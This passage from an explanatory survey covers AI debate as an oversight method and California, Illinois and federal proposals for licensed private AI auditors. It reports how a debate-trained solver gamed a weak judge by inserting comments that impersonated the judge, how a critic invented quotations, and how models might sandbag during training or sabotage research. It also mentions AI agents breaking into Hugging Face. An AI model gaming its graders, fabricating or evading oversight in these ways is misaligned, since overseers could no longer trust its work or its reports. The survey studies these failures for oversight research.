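Counting prime numbers, another of their examples, shows how a debate can settle a question that is too large for the judge to work through. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes between 1 and 16. There are actually six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Bob asks her to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She correctly says that there are four primes from 1 to 8, so she has to claim three from 9 to 16, where there are only two. Bob keeps asking her to split whichever group has the wrong count, until she has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge can then reject her total just by noticing that 15 is 3 × 5.

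If Alice's total is false, at least one half must contain an error however she divides it, and Bob can keep choosing a half with an error until one number is left. Doubling the range adds only one step, so a range of 2^60 numbers (more than a billion billion) takes 60 steps. The judge still checks only some additions and one number.

Irving and colleagues generalised this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer only the questions in a class called P. If one agent supplies a solution for H to check, H can settle the questions in NP, such as whether a school can draw up a timetable without clashes. If two agents take turns, Alice's side of question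 q wins when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further statement (x₂), and so on until H decides in her favour. Each extra turn lets H settle harder questions. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include deciding who would win a length-limited game of Go if both sides played perfectly.

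No real debate meets the theorem's conditions. Perfect play can require unlimited computing power, and a human judge has biases that a fixed algorithm doesn't. Irving and colleagues described the result as an analogy and didn't expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that the theorem establishes which answers a judge could certify, but not whether training can teach a model to find them.

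### Handwritten digits and hidden errors

Language models were too weak to debate in 2018, so the first experiment used pictures. Two agents saw a handwritten digit that the judge couldn't see. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one that it had to name in advance. They took turns revealing single pixels of the digit. The judge, a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels, then decided which claim better fitted the revealed pixels.

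When shown six random pixels, the judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When the agents chose the six pixels in a debate, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge chose among ten digits when shown random pixels but only two in the debate. In a harder version of the debate, the judge could pick any digit, and every mistake counted as a win for the dishonest agent. The honest agent then won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four, still better than the results with random pixels. However, unlike debaters who use words, who can lie about anything, these agents could not lie about a pixel.

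In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described tests in which people played both the debaters and the judges. They found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to block all but one. The dishonest debater could often build an argument containing a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they called an obfuscated argument.

A variation on the prime-number game shows why it is so troublesome. Suppose N is a 600-digit number made by multiplying two 300-digit primes that neither debater knows. Alice claims that N is prime, arguing that no number in the lower half of the range from 2 to √N divides it and that no number in the upper half does either. Bob knows she is wrong, because fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But he doesn't know which half contains the factor, and no publicly known method would find it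 in a reasonable time. To catch Alice's error, he would have to pick the correct half about a thousand times in a row.

Here Bob could show the judge the result of the fast test. Most questions about research or policy have no such test, and the judge can't solve the problem by changing who gets the benefit of the doubt. If Bob loses whenever he fails to find an error, Alice can win with an obfuscated argument, but if Alice loses whenever her argument is too long to check, she also loses when that argument is honest.

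### Repairs to the theory

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols that don't assume the honest agent has unlimited computing power. It needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent with unlimited power. The judge consults people a fixed number of times, however long the reasoning is. To check a contract drafted by AI, for example, people might need to read only a few of its sentences.

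In return, the honest agent must be able to write out its whole argument in steps that people could check if they had enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is hard because an AI system may reach an answer by a short route that only another AI could follow, and the version that people could check may be too long for the system to produce. Breaking the problem into parts and debating only some of them would avoid this, but it brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

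*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the two agents different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to assign each smaller claim a probability of being true, not find the error. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example of the 600-digit number, Bob could give each of Alice's two claims a middling probability. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't reliably show that he is wrong about one of them.

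Bob can also defeat honest arguments by slightly doubting each step. Suppose a correct argument has a thousand steps and needs every one of them. If Bob rates each step 99.9% likely and treats them as independent, he rates the whole argument only 37% likely. The guarantee that honest provers can win therefore covers only questions with a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. When there is none, the protocol rejects the claim, which is safe but not useful. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the definition of stability that had undermined the main theorem of an earlier version.

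Li and colleagues found a stronger protocol for the same class of questions. Suppose Alice argues that most of the 99 published papers on a statistical method support it, and lists 66 that do. If most papers don't support it, then at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have a better than one in four chance of catching her. But if Alice lists exactly 50 papers, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The new protocol lets him object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

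This saves a lot of work when arguments have several layers. With 99 supporting claims for each claim, the third layer contains 970,299 claims. If Bob has a one in four chance of choosing a false claim at each layer, he traces the error to the third layer about once in 64 attempts. Honesty is also each agent's best strategy whatever the other does. The guarantee holds for every question, whereas the 2025 protocol's guarantee against dishonest provers held only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these questions if it treats human judgement as a black box, so further progress will need assumptions about how people judge.

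The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has examined what it would take to rely on debate in practice. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their setting is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for instance by falsifying results. The agent works in an offline data centre that the company regularly resets. The argument needs four claims:

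1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. Further training during use stops the error rate from drifting upwards.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

None of these is established yet. A model might deliberately avoid certain good arguments during training so that training never reinforces them, and nobody has a reliable way to rule this out. The sketch does not yet supply evidence for stability. It also assumes that human judges make no large systematic errors, which it describes as likely to be one of the hardest parts to establish. It concludes that it cannot yet support a strong case that a system is safe. Even a complete version would not cover questions that involve value judgements, or settings where a few mistakes could be disastrous.

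### Does debate help a weaker judge?

Experiments often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge. In the experiments, though, researchers usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

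In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't see. The debates helped weaker judges, who did better when the debaters were more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a project led by Samuel Arnesen, found a similar pattern after training the debaters. But when a team led by Zachary Kenton tested debate in subjects such as mathematics and coding, with judges who could see everything the debaters saw, the gains were small and inconsistent.

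*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of debate's early success came from debaters finding the relevant passages for the judge. That is useful, but debate was meant to help people supervise AI systems that reason better than they do, and those people may already have all the facts.

Their own experiment gave the judge the whole problem. One model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with consultancy, the critic improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without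 gains, judges checked less when they had a critic's opinion and tended to summarise it instead. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

The proposal also needs human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement on a little-known scientific topic. One group then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, and its accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group questioned a single consultant instead, and its accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

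The improvement is encouraging because the researchers recruited many people who started with the wrong belief. Still, random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a model trained on these judgements would be rewarded for the false statement in more than 40% of cases. Groups of judges with weighted votes did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance.

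### Training a model by debate

In most of these experiments, debate helped a judge assess answers from models that had not been trained through debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate for its original purpose, training models. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued against the solution and earned whatever reward the solver missed. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

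Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did so about 90% of the time, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held up through many more training steps. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that model and the solver trained without a critic. The stability probably matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

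When the critic could write as much as it liked, its critiques grew longer, their length swayed the weak judge, and the critic soon won almost every debate. The researchers had to limit its critiques to 50 to 150 words. Even then, it learned to quibble about the wording of problems, and when the researchers weakened the judge further, it invented quotations. In another test, they rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured, and it improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

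These results count against a strong version of the central claim. Debate produced more accurate solutions, but debaters could often win by bluffing when the judge was weak. Other work from 2026 raises similar concerns. Kenton and colleagues describe a study by Wells and colleagues in which training raised the solver's accuracy, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* raises the general concern that, on questions that are hard to verify, models may become more convincing faster than they become more accurate.

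### Agents that review each other's work

A cheaper idea is to have AI agents check one another without debating. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a manager agent and eight programmer agents to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch nearly all cases and keep costs below a limit, but they couldn't do both, so they had to choose a balance. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built the software than when a single agent did.

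The researchers tried several forms of mutual review, sometimes telling reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. None reliably closed the gap. The gap closed when they put one agent in charge of safety and had the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

This experiment has only limited bearing on debate, because the agents all worked towards the same goal, none was rewarded for exposing another's mistake, and no judge chose between them. Much of the failure came from agents treating the safety of the whole system as somebody else's job, whereas a critic in a debate is there only to find mistakes. But the experiment is still a reason not to assume that developers can get debate's benefits just by telling models to review each other.

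### What developers use instead

Debate has reached the pilot level with the Google DeepMind experiment. None of the research described here identifies a released model that a developer trained by debate, but developers disclose little about training, so some may use it privately. Arcadia Alignment expects developers to become more likely to train models using protocols like debate as tasks become too difficult to supervise directly.

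Among models trained at large scale, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which writes and checks mathematical proofs, comes closest to using debate. Its developers trained an AI verifier to find problems in proofs, and added a check on the verifier so that it made up fewer problems. Li and colleagues call this "debate-like" because one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Unlike a debater, however, the verifier is trained to be accurate rather than to win.

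Simpler substitutes for debate are more common. According to Elasky and colleagues, developers already rely heavily on human experts, AI graders or both to train models on tasks that software can't check, such as creative writing. An AI grader is a model that scores answers, in effect a judge without a debate. Developers can also give the judge a critique written by a model. Such critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critiques sometimes describe flaws that aren't there.

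| Method | Running cost | Engineering effort | Help to the product now |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI grader | judge reads each answer | lowest of the three | gives a score where software can't, but models learn to fool it |
| Grader plus one critique | one more response per answer | choosing a critic that is better than the judge | more accurate scores in three of five pairings |
| Debate training | more training steps, with half of each batch spent on the critic | balancing two players that learn at once, in more complex software | two points in mathematics, and accuracy that lasts longer |

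A full debate is hard to justify over a single critique for judging answers. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, the judges did just as well. A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post about this kind of debate, objected that "it just sounds like a scaffolded grader", and the respondent conceded that the format wasn't adversarial. Developers who add a critique to a grader may therefore be adopting a reduced form of debate, without the contest that was supposed to reward honesty.

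In training, however, the contest between the systems does seem to matter. Kenton and colleagues got no benefit from a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver. But their result comes from mathematics problems with known answers, where developers can get better results by simply rewarding correct answers. Developers would need debate for research projects, long documents and difficult judgements, and nobody has yet shown that debate training works on those.

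### Rejected, unproven or waiting?

Developers haven't rejected debate. Anthropic's Dario Amodei helped invent it, Google DeepMind is still working on it, and UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* adds the gaps in its argument to the institute's research agenda.

By late 2026, it is harder to explain debate's limited adoption by saying that people can still check models' work. That explanation was reasonable when chatbots wrote short answers and direct human feedback was good enough. Models now take on projects that would occupy a skilled person for days, and reward hacking already affects ordinary training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on models that reason about how they will be graded. A model that learns to please its grader is a worse product, so the developer bears much of the loss and has a reason to want a remedy.

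Coordination isn't much of an obstacle either. If debate made a model more reliable, its developer would benefit even if no competitor used it. Debate requires extra training and engineering, but a large developer would probably accept that if the method clearly worked on valuable tasks.

Debate has seen little adoption mainly because it remains unproven where it would be most useful. The original theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, and the revised versions assume stable arguments and judges without serious systematic errors. Stronger models may not strengthen the case for debate. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the supervised system became stronger.

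A more informative experiment would use tasks that software can't check but experts could, at great expense, such as judging whether a long research report contains a serious error. It would compare a model trained by debate with one trained using a grader and a single critique, on the same computing budget. If the debate-trained model did clearly better and developers still ignored debate, cost or weak demand would become the better explanation for their not adopting it. If it did worse, developers would be right to stay with the simpler methods.

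## Regulatory markets: licensed private bodies that check AI developers

A regulatory market gives licensed private bodies the power to decide whether a developer's precautions are good enough, and it leaves the choice of method open. Formal verification and debate, by contrast, are specific methods that a developer would apply to its own systems. By late 2026 several American legislatures had taken up the idea of regulatory markets, each keeping a different part of it.

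### The proposal

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic first released their proposal in December 2019. The 2026 revision of *Regulatory Markets* describes two gaps in how governments regulate AI.

Officials struggle to turn a goal, such as keeping terrorists from getting help with weapons, into instructions for engineers, and the technology may have changed by the time they finish. Hadfield and Clark call this the technical deficit. China shows that a government can write detailed rules quickly. Its standards body requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and at most 5% of a set of acceptable ones. But Hadfield and Clark note that nobody knows how these rules will affect the quality and cost of the systems.

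The other gap is a democratic deficit. Western governments have mostly left the details, many of which involve moral choices, to standards bodies in which industry has a large say. For example, a 2021 international standards document on bias in AI offers statistical measures of unfairness. Elsewhere in the economy, legislators, judges and juries decide what counts as unlawful discrimination, and they answer to the public in ways that a committee of engineers does not.

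In a regulatory market, government sets the outcome that companies must achieve, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle. Each company chooses a licensed private regulator and can switch later. Unlike an ordinary auditor, which checks a company against somebody else's rules, the regulator writes the detailed requirements itself. It also builds the testing tools and monitors the company, and government can authorize it to collect fines. Government checks the regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences.

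Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. The government would announce a start date for licensing "red teams", groups that attack a model to find its weaknesses, and a deadline for every frontier developer to hire one. A panel of experts would judge applicants against a general principle: their testing should justify high confidence that the model doesn't make it easier for terrorists to produce certain toxins. The panel would decide what "high confidence" means, re-examine the licensed teams often at first, and add more specific requirements as it learned.

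The market is supposed to attract private investment in testing AI. Developers spend billions on making models more capable, and Hadfield and Clark doubt that public agencies could ever keep up in developing tools to control them. If every developer had to buy testing, investors would have a reason to fund companies that test well and cheaply. The same private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so a developer could satisfy different national rules with one set of tests.

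### What the market needs

The government must be able to tell a good regulator from a lax one, which is difficult when their job is to prevent rare disasters. Suppose one regulator holds each of its clients to a 1% yearly chance of a serious accident, while another allows 3%. If each oversees five developers for five years, the strict regulator has a 22% chance of seeing at least one accident, and the lax one has a 47% chance of seeing none. A government that revoked licences after accidents would often punish the wrong regulator.

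It would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, as the panel in the weapons example does. That is workable, but it brings back part of the technical deficit, since officials again need to know what good testing looks like. They would only be comparing existing methods, though, which is easier than inventing them.

The market also needs enough companies. A regulator with n equal clients might face a threat from one of them to leave unless it overlooks a problem. If the regulator refuses, it keeps (n − 1)/n of its income. If it agrees, it keeps everything unless government finds out and revokes its licence, which happens with probability q. Agreeing pays if

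1 − q > (n − 1)/n, or q < 1/n

If a regulator has ten clients, a 10% chance of getting caught is enough to remove the temptation to cheat. With two clients the chance must be 50%, and with one it must be 100%. *Regulatory Markets* says a competitive market would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies developed a particular kind of AI. It suggests limiting each regulator's market share and making it easy to switch regulators, and says regulators might expose rivals who cheat. A regulator that also tested the AI systems of banks and hospitals would depend less on any one developer.

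Private regulators would also do less to reduce the government's workload at the frontier, where there are only a handful of AI developers. The proposal is attractive partly because officials could supervise five or ten regulators instead of a thousand AI companies. With so few developers, the case for private regulators has to rest on their better tools.

Finally, government must be willing to revoke a regulator's licence. This is awkward if it has licensed only one or two, because developers, who must by law hire a licensed regulator, may then have none to hire. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the oversight of Boeing as cases where government supervised such intermediaries too little. They say their model can't make up for a lack of political will.

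### California's SB 813: from immunity to a list

The first version of California's SB 813, from 2025, resembled a regulatory market, except that developers could choose whether to take part. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that April, describes this version. The state's Attorney General would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time, based on their plans for reducing risk. These organizations would certify AI models and applications. If a certified product then injured someone or damaged property, neither its developer nor businesses that used it could be held liable unless the misconduct was intentional.

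The bill offered developers immunity for getting certified instead of requiring them to do so, and this would probably have attracted customers to the certifiers. In the example from the first section, a developer faced a 2% yearly chance of a $10 billion accident and would bear a tenth of the harm, an expected loss of $20 million a year. Immunity would remove that loss, so a certificate would be worth up to $20 million a year to the developer. But it would also remove the developer's reason to do more than the certifier required. A precaution that halved the risk would save the developer $10 million a year without immunity, but nothing with it unless the certifier required the precaution.

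The committee's staff made the same objection with a hypothetical case. A company puts certified self-driving software in its cars, notices serious faults and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The staff also warned that certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards.

Consumer groups and the technology industry opposed the bill for different reasons. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute objected to the immunity and to giving public authority to private bodies. It gave the example of a certified armed drone accidentally bringing down a passenger plane. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. The trade association TechNet wanted the state to rely on established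 standards bodies and feared that industry would have too little say. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the Attorney General's office had the technical expertise, and complained that terms such as "heightened care" were vague. The bill's sponsor, the organization Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

At the hearing, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken the immunity to a "rebuttable presumption". Courts would presume that the developer of a certified product had taken due care, but an injured person could bring evidence that it hadn't.

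The presumption disappeared too. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a January 2026 version that created a state commission on AI standards and safety and renamed the certifiers "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. From that version on, the official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) mention no special protection in court.

In June the bill still contained something like the government-set outcomes that Hadfield and Clark wanted. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) explains that a seven-member commission would write two kinds of standard. A minimum standard would test whether an AI system met California law. An advanced standard would identify systems that went well beyond what the law required, and IVOs would be the auditors qualified to apply that standard. Both standards would be voluntary for developers.

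The Chamber of Commerce now objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the standards would be advice or, in effect, regulation. TechNet worried that rules would differ from state to state, since Ohio was considering its own IVO bill and Connecticut a pilot programme. Supporters such as the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, praised the idea of the state setting outcomes and independent experts verifying them.

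The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 has no commission and no advanced standard. The final text, given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish, by January 1, 2028, criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Applicants must show expertise and independence and tell the agency which tests and measures they propose to use. Designated IVOs must report on their methods every year. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

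The law doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm done by an AI system, an audit that follows the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives developers little they didn't already have, if the Consumer Attorneys were right about what courts could already consider. The state will decide who is competent to check AI systems, but it hasn't specified what outcome the checks should measure or given developers a strong reason to buy them.

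Opposition fell as the bill was scaled back. The Senate passed the earlier version by 31 votes to 7 and the final one by 37 to 0. In a press release from his office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney calls the result both a "landmark law" and a voluntary framework. CIO Dive notes that businesses could already seek independent tests.

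### Auditors who don't exist yet

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers, which examine a company's internal controls for complying with state law. The agency can investigate misconduct and remove auditors. An earlier version banned auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bans them only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

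The register responds to an argument that industry groups had made against AB 1405 itself. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other associations wrote that the AI auditing sector was "virtually non-existent", with no agreed procedures, no rules of professional conduct and too few people for such complicated work. Several California bills, including an early version of SB 53, would have required independent audits, but none of these requirements had become law by July 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection offered the immaturity of the auditing sector as a possible explanation.

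The industry groups had a point, because a law that forced developers to hire auditors next month would mostly produce bad audits. But their argument is also circular, because few people will train as AI auditors or invest in an auditing company while nobody has to buy an audit. Hadfield and Clark proposed announcing the licensing date and the purchase requirement together, far enough ahead for companies to form. California has set dates for the supply of auditors but no date by which developers must buy audits.

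A more generous reading of the two laws is that they create institutions that a later law could require developers to use. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that governments have concentrated on what the rules for AI should be and neglected the institutions that produce and apply rules. A register of auditors and a list of IVOs are institutions of this kind. They are also cheap. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year.

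Virginia was even more cautious in 2026, passing a law that only commissioned a study of the idea. Like California's two laws, it leaves regulatory markets at the lowest level of adoption, which is adoption on paper.

### Illinois and Congress

Illinois lawmakers took the opposite course and started by creating demand for audits. Their SB 315, which passed the legislature in May 2026, applies to large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year and provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any serious departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. State officials can see the report, and the developer must publish a summary.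 OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. At the start of July, Governor JB Pritzker had not yet signed it but had indicated that he would.

This requires developers to buy an audit, but it does not yet create a regulatory market. The developer chooses its own auditor, who must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but hardly any exist for AI. The auditor checks compliance with procedures, so a developer with a weak safety framework could comply fully and still release a dangerous model.

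The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, comes closer to the original proposal. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It is a separate bill drawn from a broader one, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

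The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers by size. A "large" frontier developer has had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework, for which the government would set minimum requirements. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It would also have to retain a federally licensed IVO to assess whether the framework and the company's precautions were adequate. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the government and the developer simultaneously. Its work would cover models the company uses only internally.

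The bill would also require the government to revoke an IVO's licence if models that the IVO had verified turned out to be too risky. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This would give IVOs a reason to report problems even when a client threatened to leave.

The outcome the bill sets is less well designed. An IVO would judge whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Nobody can measure whether the benefits outweigh the risk. Deciding how much risk of mass death a useful product can justify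 is also the sort of moral choice that Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make, but the bill would leave much of it to a private company.

A smaller problem is that the bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials could raise this threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less compute, the bill will not cover some of those models.

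| | *Regulatory Markets* | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire a checker? | yes | no | yes, every year | yes, and more often for the largest |
| Who decides which checkers are qualified? | government, by licence | a state agency, under criteria due by 2028 | the developer, within general auditing standards | the developer for audits, government for IVOs |
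| What does the checker judge? | an outcome set by government | risk, by methods the checker proposes | compliance with the law | the developer's framework, and for the largest whether risk is acceptable |
| Status | proposal | signed September 9, 2026 | passed the legislature in May 2026 | introduced July 23, 2026 |

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on September 15 that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, which was still before Congress. OpenAI had never before backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. Anthropic had gone further in June, when Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and said the government should be able to block unsafe models, as it can with aircraft.

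One would expect companies with a coordination problem to support a binding rule. However, a yearly audit delays nothing and costs little, so a developer that wanted one could buy one on its own. The two companies may also prefer one federal law to a different law in each state, and one of the FRONTIER Act's stated purposes is to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Their support is good evidence that compulsory audits are politically possible, but weaker evidence that the companies would have accepted a regulator able to stop a launch.

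### When the audited company pays

All of these schemes allow the developer to pay the body that checks it. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act forbid payments that depend on the result. An experiment in India suggests that such a ban is not enough.

The state of Gujarat requires many heavily polluting factories to submit yearly reports from private environmental auditors, and each factory used to choose and pay its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator over two years and published the results in 2013. They took 473 factories and picked about half at random for a new system with four changes:

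1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
3. Other engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke. The researchers had independent measurements taken and found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, so the auditors had evidently invented or adjusted them. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

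Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely pollution varies between factories. The regulator had received honest reports and could punish violations, so the managers of the dirtiest factories had a reason to clean up. Few tests of any kind of auditing have measured its effect on the harm itself, which is the highest level of adoption used here.

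The old system could fail even without bribes, because an auditor who reported violations could expect the factory to hire somebody else the next year. Banning payments that depend on the result doesn't remove that threat, since the developer still chooses the auditor. AB 1405's weaker rule on jobs also gives auditors a reason to be lenient, because they can hope for a job offer from the developer as soon as the audit ends.

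The four changes were tested as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, although the bonus for accuracy began only in the second year. Smoke is also easier to check than a frontier model, because a second engineer with the same instrument should get roughly the same reading, whereas two competent red teams may find different weaknesses. Government could still have a second team repeat part of the first team's work, and look more closely at auditors who regularly miss what others find.

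The experiment poses a harder problem for the theory of regulatory markets, because the changes that made the audits honest included taking away the factory's freedom to choose its auditor. In Hadfield and Clark's model, that freedom makes regulators compete, which leads them to invest in better technology. Hadfield and Clark rely on government to catch lax regulators and revoke their licences, but Gujarat's auditors also needed the state's approval, and most still slanted their reports in the factories' favour.

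There could still be a market if government or a common fund assigned the work and auditors competed for it by finding real problems accurately and at low cost. Anthropic leans toward this approach in its June proposals, as quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It suggests public or pooled funding, so that no evaluator depends on a single developer, and would let evaluators publish their criticisms.

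A 2026 case shows why pooled funding matters even for a nonprofit. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article republished on Sen. Jerry McNerney's website, reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of credits for running OpenAI's models, and that OpenAI provided the credits for free. METR did the work with a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

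An evaluator that can't afford such an inquiry without the company's help can do the next one only if the company agrees. Free credits aren't a fee that METR could keep as income, though, and they don't show that OpenAI influenced the findings. Relying on a related model is a separate weakness, because that model might have the same blind spots as the one under investigation, or be less likely to report its faults.

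A developer large enough for the FRONTIER Act's top tier earns at least $1.7 billion a year on average, so two inquiries of this size would take less than 0.05% of its revenue. For a nonprofit, $800,000 a year in computing costs alone is a serious expense. If all the largest developers paid into a fund in proportion to their revenue, each one's contribution would be negligible. Delay is the safety tax that might deter them, but it would arise only if the evaluator could hold up a release.

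### Insurance instead of a licence

Compulsory liability insurance, which the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued for in detail, is an alternative way to get private bodies to check developers. The state would leave companies liable for the harm they cause and require them to hold enough insurance to pay for it. Insurers would lose their own money if they underestimated the danger, so they would inspect developers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. The government wouldn't have to define an acceptable outcome or decide which testing methods are good.

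This approach reverses the incentive that made the audits in Gujarat unreliable. Auditors can keep clients by overlooking problems, but an insurer that does so may have to pay for the harm. The approach also relies on liability, which the first version of SB 813 would have removed for developers that obtained a certificate.

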